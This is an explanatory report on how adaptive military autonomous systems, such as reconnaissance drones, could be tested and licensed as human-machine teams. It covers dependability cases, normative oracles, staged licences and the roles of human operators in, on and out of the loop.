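# Human Oversight and Human-Machine Teaming in Licensed Adaptive Military Systems

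## Adaptive military systems and why passing a test once is not enough

An adaptive military system is a machine that selects some of its own actions toward a goal, and whose response to the same input can change after it enters service, through learning or a software update. Drones, ground vehicles and undersea vehicles can all be adaptive. Armed forces want these systems for dangerous or tedious work, for reactions faster than a person's, and for places where radio links fail. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports that some drones in Ukraine already rely on basic autonomy for guidance.

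Armies test equipment before they rely on it, but a test result holds only while the equipment in service matches what was tested. An adaptive machine can drift from the tested version even if nobody touches the hardware. One proposed answer is to license such machines for stated missions and conditions, with renewal, much as governments license drivers. The licence would often cover a human-machine team, meaning the people and machines that carry out a mission together, judged by their joint result.

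The operator of a small reconnaissance drone (the person who directs, monitors or can stop the machine during a mission) gives it something to photograph, such as a bridge. The drone's software plans a route, flies it, and replans when something gets in the way. The operator watches a map and a video feed, and can redraw the route or order the drone home. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the US Department of Defense, uses a similar aircraft as an example. The difficult condition in that example is wind, which pushes the aircraft off its path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate. These errors matter much more among trees and utility poles than over open ground.

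### Automation, autonomy and adaptation

A drone that flies a fixed list of waypoints is automated. In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), the Autonomy Community of Interest's working group on testing defined automation as a system performing only the specific actions its designers gave it, typically by following simple rules with predetermined responses. The group reserved "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment.

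That is a demanding definition, and the group acknowledged a long-running debate over the two words. For most purposes, it is enough to say that an autonomous system selects some of its own actions toward a goal without a command for each one. The reconnaissance drone qualifies because it chooses its own route, although a person still chooses the target and decides whether it flies. Bornstein (2015), the head of the Community of Interest, wrote in the briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* that "Neither Warfighter nor machine is truly autonomous".

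A system can be autonomous without learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one way to do the task. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data without explicit programming, is a subset of artificial intelligence. So the drone could plan its routes with hand-written rules and be fully autonomous. If it also carried an obstacle detector that had learned from thousands of photographs and had not changed since, it would contain a learned part but still not be adaptive.

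People also confuse randomness with adaptation. A route planner that breaks ties randomly is nondeterministic, meaning that it may produce different routes from identical inputs. Testers can measure this variation by running the planner many times. Repeated runs of an adaptive planner today cannot measure how it will respond next month, because it may have changed by then.

### Four ways the behaviour can change

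If the developers train the drone's obstacle detector and freeze it before delivery, the detector is in the easiest category to test and the one that official procedure handles best. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) as the most mature area. A frozen detector still faces data drift, which is when the images it receives in service stop resembling those it was trained on, for example because snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage. Strictly, a drone with only frozen models is autonomous and not adaptive, but drift can still make its old test scores an unreliable guide to its current performance.

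Suppose the developers collect a month of flight data, retrain the detector and install the new version between missions. The drone will look the same but may respond differently to the same power line. According to the Department of Defense manual, even several training runs on the same data can produce different models. At least an update has a date and a version number, and someone can test it before installation and restore the old version afterward.

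There is no such pause when a machine learns during a mission. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this dynamic learning, says it is not yet widespread, and warns that test results for such a system are only a snapshot. Its example is a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could matter a lot on the next stretch of brown terrain. Similarly, the drone might brush a hedge once and then steer well clear of every dark green shape, using more battery. New learning can also overwrite most of the system's original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The system is most likely to forget how to handle rare situations, because they never come up on routine flights. Manual 5000.101 does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial, error and reward,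 so its procedures would not cover a drone that learned in flight by that method.

Finally, the operator may adapt while the machine stays the same. After forty quiet flights, the operator may look at the video less. Or the operator may notice that the drone handles gusts badly and start taking over early, an improvement that won't appear in any software log. Crews also find new uses for old equipment. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, a weapon for static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Tate and colleagues therefore include human learning, along with machine learning and design changes, among the reasons for rebuilding confidence in a system, though it is hard to decide how much retesting each kind of change deserves.

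### How a weapon ordinarily gets accepted

In the United States, a new weapon ordinarily goes through four kinds of evaluation. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers check the system against its technical requirements while there is still time to fix the design. In operational testing, testers judge whether it is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal when its users operate it under realistic conditions. In safety certification, an approval authority formally acknowledges that the system meets specific safety requirements. In legal review, lawyers examine whether the weapon would breach international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to conduct this review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

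The Department of Defense working group stressed that even good test results are only evidence for a certification board and then for a senior official, who decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational test, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires monitoring for changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests. A Department of Defense guidebook recommends the same principles for autonomous systems without weapons, such as unarmed drones. Practice has sometimes lagged behind policy. A 2015 working group cited a finding by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, that the autonomous technologies then in the field had bypassed formal testing under the pressure of recent wars.

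### The four testing difficulties

The working group named four difficulties that make autonomous systems hard to test: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and human-machine communication.

A state is one complete combination of the conditions around the machine, the contents of its memory and the mission it is on. The state space is the set of all of them, and it grows exponentially as conditions are added. Take ten conditions for the drone: wind speed, wind direction, visibility, light, temperature, rain, terrain, obstacle density, battery charge and radio quality. Give each one ten possible values. The number of combinations is

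$$10^{10} = 10{,}000{,}000{,}000.$$

At one hour per test flight, a single drone flying day and night would need about 1.1 million years to cover all 10 billion combinations of conditions. A simulator that ran a thousand flights a second would finish in about 116 days, but that count leaves out the operator's choices. Suppose that at five points in the flight the operator can accept the route, redraw it, fly by hand, hold position or change the target. Each combination of conditions then has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of choices. That makes roughly 31 trillion cases, which would take the same simulator about 990 years. These numbers are only illustrative, but the Department of Defense guidebook also puts the possible conditions and scenarios at billions to trillions.

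One objection is that testing a good sample of flights should be enough, just as pollsters interview a sample of people rather than everyone. Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either, and the working group called the belief that anyone does a "misguided assumption".

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, gave two reasons why testing a sample of situations is not enough. First, a fair sample requires knowing how often each situation will arise. For autonomous systems this is likely to be unknown, and an enemy looking for untested situations makes it harder to predict. Second, the systems' behaviour is too irregular for standard statistical designs to guarantee coverage. If a conventional aircraft is steady in winds of 10 and 20 knots, an engineer can reasonably expect it to be steady at 15. But a learned obstacle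 detector might work in fog and at dusk separately, yet fail when the two combine.

Adaptation makes the sampling problem worse. To show with 95% confidence that the drone crashes less than once in a million flights, testers would need about three million independent flights without a crash, all under conditions representative of real use. If the developers then retrain the planner, those flights are evidence about the previous version. They still count for something, but how much depends on how well the developers can argue that the new version resembles the old one. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military already accepts explosives based on analysis, with failure odds too small to confirm by testing, so the lack of a direct test does not necessarily rule a system out. They also exempt simple systems. An anti-lock brake that responds to a threshold on one sensor raises no new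 testing problem, and neither would a drone whose only independent decision was to fly home on low battery.

Unpredictable environments are the second difficulty, and an uncomfortable one, because coping with unfamiliar conditions is much of the reason to buy an autonomous machine. Someone might string a cable overnight between two buildings on the drone's route, or soldiers near the bridge might hear the drone and hide their vehicles, changing the scene it came to photograph. A simulator contains only the hazards and reactions that its builders thought of. Better intelligence helps only to a degree, since adversaries deliberately conceal their tactics and mislead observers.

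Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when parts of a system interact. Suppose the drone's planner favours sheltered air in high wind, while its collision software keeps it away from walls. Each part passes its own test. But in a windy street, the planner steers the drone towards the walls for shelter and the collision software steers it away, over and over, until the battery runs low. Interactions with people can also produce emergent behaviour. If the planner learns from approvals, and a tired operator approves short routes fastest, it may start to propose short routes through places the drone should avoid. Testing the planner without the operator would not reveal this problem.

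That leaves human-machine communication, which the Department of Defense working group used to mean handoffs and the exchange of information between operator and machine. If the drone turns around halfway to the bridge, it may have detected a cable, lost its satellite position or run low on battery, and each of these calls for a different response. An operator who cannot tell which it was may override a correct manoeuvre and fly the drone into the cable. This matters because the operator is traditionally expected to handle whatever testing missed. The working group observed that certification often assumes a human can compensate for brittle software, which cannot cope with errors or new situations. That assumption becomes less reliable as the machine's decisions become harder to follow and its radio contact more intermittent.

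### Dependability belongs to the team

Dependability combines safety, security, reliability and mission performance. For the drone, that means avoiding collisions, resisting attempts to hijack its radio link, working flight after flight, and returning with usable pictures of the bridge. These goals conflict. For example, never taking off in wind makes the drone safer but means it completes fewer missions.

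None of this depends on the aircraft alone. If two operators fly the same drone with the same software, but only one recognises when the wind estimate is wrong and takes over before the drone reaches the power lines, while the other trusts the map, their crash rates will differ. So will the number of missions they abort unnecessarily. The operating procedure also matters. Sparrow and colleagues argued that the performance of a human-machine system is typically sensitive to the details of how and when the human and machine interact, which makes the procedure partly a matter of design. They discussed the 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian at night even though a safety driver was on board.

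Aviation authorities used to be able to assess the aircraft and the crew separately. According to a National Research Council passage that the 2015 working group quoted, this was acceptable because nearly all of the "intelligence" in the system belonged to the people, and the standards for crew and aircraft were mostly independent. Once operator and machine share the judgment, passing separate assessments no longer shows that they will work dependably as a team. There is no settled replacement for those assessments, and in 2025 the Department of Defense guidebook still described the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature.

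## What a licence for an autonomous system would consist of

Tate and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a single licence should in many cases cover operator and machine together. It would specify missions, conditions and a concept of operations, the written plan for how people will use the system. They call the approach evidence-based licensure. Granting the licence would mean that the authority had enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond doubt that the system was dependable. Flying a small drone over an empty training range calls for less assurance than flying it over a town.

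The approach comes from software safety. Regulators used to judge safety-critical software largely by the process its developers had followed. According to Tate and colleagues, this came to seem inadequate as the software in aviation, medicine and civil engineering grew more complex, and safety engineers began to ask for explicit claims backed by evidence. In 2007 a National Research Council committee recommended the same for critical systems in general. Autonomy adds a further demand, because the machine must not only carry out commands faithfully but also, as Tate and colleagues put it, "dependably command itself".

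### Claim, evidence, argument and limits

The licence is based on a collection of dependability cases. Each case consists of an explicit claim about how the system behaves, the evidence for it, and an argument linking the two.

The reconnaissance drone's developers might claim that it will not crash into obstacles. That claim depends on lower-level ones, such as that the drone can detect man-made structures in flight, and each of these needs its own support. In theoretical computer science, any such claim breaks down into safety claims about what will never happen (the drone never touches a power line) and liveness claims about what must eventually happen (the drone returns with a photograph of the bridge). A licence needs both kinds, because a drone that never took off could satisfy the safety claims without doing its job.

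Evidence can concern the process (how the developers built the system) or the product. Product evidence includes test results and mathematical proofs about the software. Tate and colleagues would also consider the system's record in similar conditions, the developer's track record, and successful use of the same module in other machines.

The argument linking the evidence to the claim is easy to neglect. If the claim concerns flights in a wooded valley and the evidence is two thousand safe flights over desert, someone has to explain why the desert flights are relevant.

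A licence also sets an operating envelope, meaning the missions, conditions and teaming modes within which it holds. This envelope is harder to set for some systems than for others. In their companion volume on technical problems, Tate and colleagues suggest measuring how "cohesive" a system's performance is, meaning how steadily it works across a continuous range of conditions, such as wind speeds. Suppose that two drones each fail on one flight in ten. If the first fails only in winds above 20 knots, its performance is cohesive, and the authority can license it for winds up to 20 knots. If the second fails at random, its performance is not cohesive. No boundary will separate its good flights from its bad ones, so the authority has little choice but to refuse the licence.

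### Licensing a team, one mode at a time

According to *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), an authority would in some situations certify only the combinations of human and system that work together dependably. The drone might therefore be licensed for use with operators from one training course but not with those from another.

A licensing authority that examines only the machine could miss errors made before the machine is used. In 1999, a GPS-guided US Air Force bomb killed three journalists when it hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for Technology and Society, the robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot Missy Cummings attributes the error to faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch it. A perfect test record for the bomb would not have prevented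 the error, because the coordinates were wrong before the aircraft took off. The team covered by a licence may therefore have to include the people who prepare maps and review targets, as well as the operators.

The licence would also specify a teaming mode, the division of work between operator and machine. Modes range from the operator flying by remote control to the machine doing everything. Tate and colleagues doubt that all of a system's modes would receive licences at the same time. They hope that success in the easier modes will build confidence in the harder ones.

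According to the companion volume, remote control and full autonomy both involve little collaboration. In modes between these two, the operator and machine constantly exchange requests, suggestions and corrections, and this exchange is the hardest part to validate. A mode in which the operator approves every change of route may therefore be safer than full autonomy but need more work to license.

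Tate and colleagues sketch a natural order of licences for the drone, based on wind and terrain. The table adds example teaming modes to their order.

| Licence | Wind | Terrain | Teaming mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Light | Flat and open | Drone plans its route; operator watches and can stop it |
| Second | Strong | Flat and open | Same as the first |
| Third | Light | Trees, buildings and poles | Operator approves every change of route |
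| Fourth | Strong | Trees, buildings and poles | Operator approves every change of route |

The second and third licences could come in either order, but holding both does not amount to holding the fourth, because the combination of strong wind and obstacles needs its own test flights. Strong wind may push the drone three metres off its path, which hardly matters over a field but could be the whole gap between a tree and a power line. The obstacle tests took place in light wind, so they did not include that drift.

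Tate and colleagues would let the army field the system before the fourth licence, as soon as the licensed missions are useful enough, even if those are only daytime flights in fair weather. Data from those flights would then support an application for wider limits.

### A dependability case that depends on the operator

Suppose the drone can detect a power line but relies on its operator to tell it to stop. A short dependability case, with invented numbers, might look like this.

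> The claim is that when the drone approaches a power line, the team will stop it short of the line at least 95 times in 100. This applies only in daylight, with a working radio link, a ground speed of at most 8 metres per second, and one operator watching one drone. In tests, the detector gave a warning at least 120 metres from the line in 995 of 1,000 approaches. The radio took at most 2 seconds to carry the warning and the reply, and the drone always stopped within 3 seconds of receiving the order. At 8 metres per second, the drone takes 15 seconds to cover 120 metres, so the operator has at least 10 seconds to give the order. In 600 trials with unannounced warnings, operators did so within 10 seconds 594 times. The chance of a timely warning followed by a timely order is therefore about 0.995 × 0.99, or 98.5%. The gap between that figure and 95% allows for luck in the trials.

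If the drone keeps the same speed through the air, a tailwind of 5 metres per second raises its speed over the ground to 13 metres per second, and it reaches the line in about 9.2 seconds. After subtracting the time for radio and braking, the operator has 4.2 seconds to react instead of 10, and the 594 successes no longer support the claim. A wind limit therefore also limits how fast the operator must react. Because wind disturbs the drone's speed estimate, the team may not know that it has left its operating envelope.

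A sceptical licensing body would probably question the 600 trials first. Operators who get a warning every few minutes expect the next one, but in service they might see one a month and may well be slower to react. The case also omits false alarms. A detector that gave frequent false warnings could satisfy the claim even as operators learned to ignore it.

### Normative oracles: answer key, grader and score

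The evidence in that case depends on someone having decided what counts as a timely warning and a timely order. Software testers call this kind of standard an "oracle" and compare what a system did against it. Tate and colleagues define a normative oracle as having three parts, which they loosely call "the answer key", "the grader" and "the score".

For the drone, the answer key might be that it must stay at least ten metres from any wire. The grader could be a tracking station on the ground that compares the drone's position with a surveyed map of the wires. The score might be pass or fail, or the drone's smallest distance from a wire in metres. The grader should not use the drone's own estimate of its position, because that estimate could be wrong.

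An oracle can identify failures without containing the best answer. Tate and colleagues observe that recognising when a vehicle has got stuck is much easier than choosing a good path through rough terrain. Some oracles could run automatically, while others would consist of expert opinion.

Behaviour is easiest to score at the most detailed and most general levels. Engineers know what voltage a circuit should have, and anyone can tell whether the drone came back. The companion volume argues that behaviour between these levels is the hardest to capture and the most useful for a licence. Its example is a driverless car that obeys every traffic law but hesitates too long at stop signs, or picks routes with too many left turns at busy times. No single sensor can measure good driving. For the drone, the equivalent might be circling the bridge for so long that soldiers below notice it.

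Testers would also need to examine how the machine reached its decisions. If a vehicle hits a tree, Tate wants instruments that can show whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, failed to understand that trees are impassable, planned badly, or hit the tree to avoid something worse, because each calls for a different repair. For a learning system, the companion volume proposes an oracle that checks whether the algorithm's numerical weights settle. A system whose weights kept oscillating would score poorly even if its choices so far had been reasonable.

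The operator needs an oracle too, which could check whether the stop order came within ten seconds and whether the operator left the drone alone when its route was fine. A separate oracle for the interaction would catch failures that neither the operator nor the software causes alone. For example, the operator might take manual control while the collision software is still steering, so that for two seconds they steer in opposite directions. Both might score well individually, because the operator reacted promptly and the software avoided the nearest wall.

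Teamwork is difficult to score because there is often more than one good way to work together. If either the drone or the operator can correct for a gust, an oracle that accepts the correction from only one of them would mark good teamwork as a failure whenever the other made it. Tate and colleagues look for standards in coactive design, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other, but they concede that it supplies no metrics.

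Developers can also build an oracle's check into the machine, for example by making the drone stop automatically ten metres from a wire. The check then becomes part of a run-time monitor, which needs a new oracle of its own. Tate and colleagues cite a bug in the Boeing 787 as an example of what can happen without one. The aircraft's developers built a test for misaligned packets of transponder data into the routine that handled such errors, but set no standard for the routine's own performance. They therefore did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

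### Where the evidence comes from

Tate and colleagues propose a test framework with three parts. The first is a normative model, a comprehensive set of oracles written as software wherever possible. It provides a reference for good behaviour in a given situation and, unlike a simulator, does not imitate the drone or the weather.

The second part is a testbed, in which the drone's real software runs in a virtual environment. The normative model can also stand in here for modules that do not exist yet. Developers could test a finished route planner with an idealised obstacle detector, then swap in the real detector and see how much the scores fall. People can take part as operators or adversaries. The third part is the physical drone, running the same software outdoors.

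The companion volume describes four kinds of evidence that a licensing body could draw on beyond passing tests. One kind, evidence from design, comes from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has certain properties. One of these techniques, model checking, searches every state in a model of the system for a violation of a stated rule. The drone's developers might use it to prove that a stop order always overrides the route planner. Such proofs avoid the sampling problem, but according to the companion volume, many systems are too complex for them, including some small autonomous ones. Proving that the code correctly implements a planning algorithm is also not enough, because the algorithm itself might choose bad routes.

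Historical consistency means a record of steady or improving scores from early development into service. Tate and colleagues trust such a record more than a single set of passes at the end. The oracles must stay the same, or a rising score could mean only that the standard had dropped.

Developers' success in correcting faults is evidence of how well they understand their design. They probably understand it if they can diagnose why the drone missed a wire and fix the fault without causing new ones elsewhere, and probably do not if three fixes in a row fail. A successful fix is weaker evidence when the detector is learned, because retraining on more pictures of wires may remove the fault without anyone finding out what caused it.

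Finally, demonstrated robustness is acceptable behaviour in situations the system has not met before. The drone might slow down and alert its operator when it first encounters wires coated in ice, for example. Tate and colleagues consider a graceful response to the unexpected much stronger evidence than success on a planned mission. It is certainly closer to what an army needs to know. But the irregular behaviour that makes sampling unreliable is also a problem here, because a drone that has coped with ten surprises may still fail badly on the eleventh.

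### Certificates, legal reviews and qualifications

In Tate and colleagues' terms, authorities certify individual dependability cases and license the system based on all the cases together. The drone could have a certificate for detecting power lines and still have no licence to fly.

Existing military approvals assess the aircraft and the pilot separately. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland study, contrasts two naval procedures. A flight clearance is an engineering process for reducing risk, in which officials certify that an aircraft can do its mission safely when flown by a qualified pilot. Qualifying the pilot is largely a matter of trust, because a commanding officer has to rely on that pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. An autonomous aircraft takes over some of those decisions, and a flight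 clearance does not cover them because officials grant it on the assumption that a qualified pilot will make them.

British defence safety practice expresses this division by requiring equipment to be "safe to operate" and the people who use it to "operate safely". Engineers are mainly responsible for the first, and commanders and crews for the second. In the power line example, the 120-metre warning is part of making the drone safe to operate, and the 10-second order is part of operating it safely. The drone stops in time only if the warning and the order work together, so a licence for the team would also have to cover how they combine.

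A legal review determines whether a weapon is lawful, which is a separate question from whether it is reliable enough to use. If the lawyers approve a weapon only for certain targets, the licence would need to include that restriction.

### How far the driving licence comparison holds

The comparison with driving is partly sound. A driving licence covers certain vehicles and purposes, and a car licence does not necessarily permit someone to drive a bus. A military licence could similarly limit a system to certain missions and conditions.

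*Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) describes the work of Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, two University of Michigan researchers who argued that self-driving vehicles, like human drivers, should have to pass a licensing test. One reason they gave was that sensors and software vary between manufacturers much as abilities vary between people. According to them, most driving tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules, and the physical skill of handling a vehicle.

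London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a road test can be short only because examiners can take ordinary human abilities for granted. A person who can navigate a simple course and knows the rules can presumably also handle situations the test left out. For example, examiners don't check whether a seventeen-year-old knows that a child may follow a ball into the street, but a machine could pass the same test without any such understanding.

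*Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 that illustrates the problem. A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but could not avoid hitting her. Its software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, so it began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually correct, and an examiner would give credit for it, but no road test checks whether the driver knows not to do it with a person under the car.

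One response is to adapt the human tests. The blog post *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018) reports an interview in which Cummings argued that driverless cars should have to pass a vision test. According to the post, California tests the eyesight of human drivers but not the software that combines a car's radar, lidar (laser ranging) and ultrasound. A vision test seems a sensible minimum, though it would have to be much longer than an eye chart because, unlike a person, a machine that can read the letters may not recognise a lorry lying on its side.

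In her Technology and Society essay, Cummings sets a stricter standard for weapons, requiring proof through objective and rigorous testing that an autonomous weapon performs better than people in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought the Tomahawk missile met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, and that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. The comparison with people gives the licensing body a concrete baseline, which "sufficient assurance" does not. But a machine could perform better than people on average and still occasionally make mistakes that no person would make, so average performance alone is not enough to set the limits of a licence.

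The comparison also assumes that practice in easy conditions prepares a driver for hard ones. Many places license teenagers in stages for this reason. In Maryland, according to the companion volume, new drivers may not carry most passengers under 18 without a qualified supervisor for the first 151 days, and may not drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m. except for purposes such as work or school. An accident restarts the 18-month provisional period. But driving in sunshine does not improve a driverless car's performance in snow. The improvement would have to come from a software upgrade, as Fortune (2015) reported from an analysis of Google's cars, although machine learning could change that.

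The drone receives its licences in sequence, as the teenager does, but a frozen drone does not get better at flying between the first licence and the second unless its developers install a new version. The authority only learns more about what the drone can do. Good behaviour in light wind is therefore a weak reason to allow flights in strong wind.

Driving licences also create trust. Li et al. (2018) point out that taxi passengers do not try to understand how the driver makes decisions, but take the licence as a sign of adequate training and good health. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland et al., 2026) suggests that familiar routines like driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. But if soldiers trust a drone because it has passed something called a driving test, they may watch it less closely than the evidence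 warrants.

London and Danks would replace the single exam with a process similar to the approval of new drugs. Approval would cover the vehicle's hardware and software together with the developers' assumptions about where and how people will use it. A delivery truck that runs between a few fixed depots would need a new evaluation before delivering to any address in a city, even if its hardware and software had not changed. Tying approval to these assumptions makes a narrow operating envelope useful, because the envelope excludes many of the situations in which the machine's missing abilities would matter.

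Approval would then come in stages. Developers would begin by looking for the vehicle's points of failure in simulations and on controlled tracks. They would then monitor its use in real settings, first in ideal conditions and later in difficult ones. For a longer period after that, trained engineers would supervise the vehicle and record every intervention. Monitoring would continue after approval, as it does for drugs. London and Danks regard a claim like "two million miles without an accident" as fairly uninformative, since it leaves out where and in what conditions the vehicle drove.

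Henry Liu of the University of Michigan prefers a simpler threshold. In an interview with Fortune (2024), he argued that companies confident enough to deploy widely should find a basic competency test easy, but acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. A threshold test could screen out the worst systems with little effort, but it would not establish the limits within which the rest are dependable. The two proposals are compatible if the basic test comes first.

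London and Danks admit that staged approval slows development and makes test subjects of other road users who never consented. People living beneath a military drone have even less say. Conditions in war are also unlikely to arise in order from easy to difficult, so a military licensing body might have to decide on licences for difficult conditions with less experience than a civilian regulator would want.

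Licensing depends on honest reporting. Cruise's crash report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and regulators soon suspended the company's operating permit. The chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut Cruise down. Losing the permit did not change the software, but it gave other companies a strong reason to report honestly. London and Danks would let the regulator demand all data from design, development and testing, with protection for trade secrets. A military licensing body would need similar access to its contractors' records.

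### Joining licences for parts into a licence for the whole

Retesting the entire system after every change would be slow and expensive. Tate and colleagues therefore want to license parts separately and combine the results, but they do not know how to do this reliably.

The simplest difficulty is that a system's parts may have different limits. In the companion volume's example of a driverless lorry, the navigation software works anywhere and the route planner can handle rough terrain, but the drivetrain needs smooth tarmac. The licence must therefore restrict the whole lorry to smooth tarmac.

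Parts must also supply each other with good enough information. The companion volume illustrates this with figures for a lorry at a junction. The car detector works reliably out to 200 metres. The module that tracks cars needs detections at 150 metres, and the one that identifies through traffic needs them at 190, so the detector meets both requirements. If an update cut its range to 170 metres, tracking would still work, but the lorry's assessment of whether the junction was clear would no longer be reliable. Engineers can check for such mismatches automatically if someone has written down every requirement.

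The harder cases involve requirements that nobody wrote down. A delivery drone may have one licensed module that finds its position and another that follows major roads while avoiding trees and wires. Even if both work perfectly, the drone could hit a moving car, because neither licence covers moving obstacles. Emergent behaviour adds to the difficulty, since the planner and the collision software that together steered the drone back and forth in a windy street could each have stayed within their own licence.

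Operators add another part to the combination, and the power line case shows that a few seconds can decide whether it works.

Tate and colleagues list several other unsolved problems that would directly affect the licence. They lack a dependable way to turn ordinary-language requirements, such as "avoid attracting attention", into oracles that software can apply. There is no established method for deciding how much confidence a proof, a thousand simulated flights and a year of service together justify. If requirements change during development, the developers must change the design and then repair every dependability case that relied on the old design. The testbed and the oracles can contain mistakes, so they need testing too. In 2016, Tate and colleagues concluded that progress up to then was not enough to support fielding systems that can learn.

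Three years later, Tate still presented licensure as a proposal, but one that extended existing practice in safety and cybersecurity. He named two US defence bodies that already worked much like certifying bodies, the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group and the Joint Services-Software Safety Authorities. Their work had little connection with system development or other testing, and Tate expected integrating the three to be a major cultural and organisational challenge.

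## What human operators do in a human-machine team

An authority must first know what the person in a human-machine team does before it can license the team. Armed forces usually describe this by the operator's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing a situation, deciding what to do and acting. An operator in the loop must approve an action before the machine carries it out. An operator on the loop lets the machine act but can stop it. An operator out of the loop cannot affect the action once the machine has begun. These categories do not cover remote control, where the machine proposes nothing, or partnership, where the person and the machine each do part of the job and help with the other's part.

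Suppose the reconnaissance drone now supports an artillery strike on a rocket launcher that has been firing from somewhere along a forest road. The unarmed drone has to find the launcher and send its position to an artillery battery. The battery's commander decides whether to fire, and nobody can call the shells back after that. The commander keeps that decision throughout, and only the drone operator's work changes.

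### Five roles in one strike-support task

| Role | What the operator sees | What the operator decides | What the operator can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Live video and flight instruments | Where to fly, where to look, which vehicle is the launcher, when to send its position | Any flight command, by giving another; a position report, until the battery fires |
| Approving each action (in the loop) | A vehicle the drone proposes as the launcher, with a picture and map position | Yes or no to each report | An approved report, until the battery fires |
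| Monitoring with a power to stop (on the loop) | The drone's track, its detections and a 20-second countdown before each report | Whether to cancel | A report during the countdown, or afterwards until the battery fires |
| Setting goals and limits beforehand (out of the loop) | Maps and intelligence before launch; nothing during the flight | Search area, type of vehicle, time limit | The whole plan before launch; nothing afterwards |
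| Interdependent partner | Video, the drone's planned next move, and which detections it is unsure of | Whatever the drone judges poorly, and when to take over a step | Individual steps, such as a label or a route, and the report until the battery fires |

Approving and monitoring differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator looks away for a minute, a drone that needs approval delays the strike, while a drone on a countdown may mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a target and send its position to the battery. Monitoring also depends on the radio link. If jamming cuts the link, an operator who was on the loop is now out of the loop, although nobody chose that arrangement. A licence for monitoring would therefore need a rule for lost contact, for example that the drone sends no reports until the link returns.

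Operators who are out of the loop during a mission may still have influenced it beforehand. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* discusses the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns that defend ships against incoming threats. The crew switches the gun on and sets minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at targets by itself. The crew watches and can physically disable it, which puts them on the loop, but much of their control lies in the limits they set earlier. Those limits can be wrong, and the guns will also destroy a friendly target that falls within them.

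A licence would have to specify the operator's powers directly, because the word "autonomous" does not establish which of these roles the operator has. Schraagen points out that under the US definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets after activation is autonomous even if an operator can override it. NATO defines autonomy as functioning without outside intervention.

### Four functions that designers can automate separately

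Two operators can both be "in the loop", approving every report, and still do very different jobs. One watches raw video of a road and has to spot a launcher and mark it. The other sees a single cropped picture labeled "launcher, 92%". Both give the final approval, but for the second operator the software has already done most of the searching and much of the classification.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the drone, the functions are pointing the camera, recognising vehicles, deciding whether to send a report and transmitting it. Both screens leave the decision to the operator but differ in how much of the analysis the software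 does.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects its operators' mental workload, situation awareness (how well they understand what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision.

The cropped picture probably reduces workload and lets one operator cover more road. But that operator has not seen the rest of the road and may not know that a bus has stopped 50 metres from the launcher. After six months of approving labels, the operator may also have become worse at recognising launchers. Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A licensing body would still have to test which screen works better, but it can use the model to decide what to measure.

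Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. When the search for launchers is automated, the operator checks the software's candidates instead of finding launchers. Checking needs different training, and good scores at searching do not show that someone can do it.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels of autonomy

Before the four-function model, designers commonly ranked automation on a single scale. Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, with ten levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves, which roughly corresponds to the person being in the loop. At level 6, the computer gives the person time to stop an action before carrying it out, which roughly corresponds to being on the loop.

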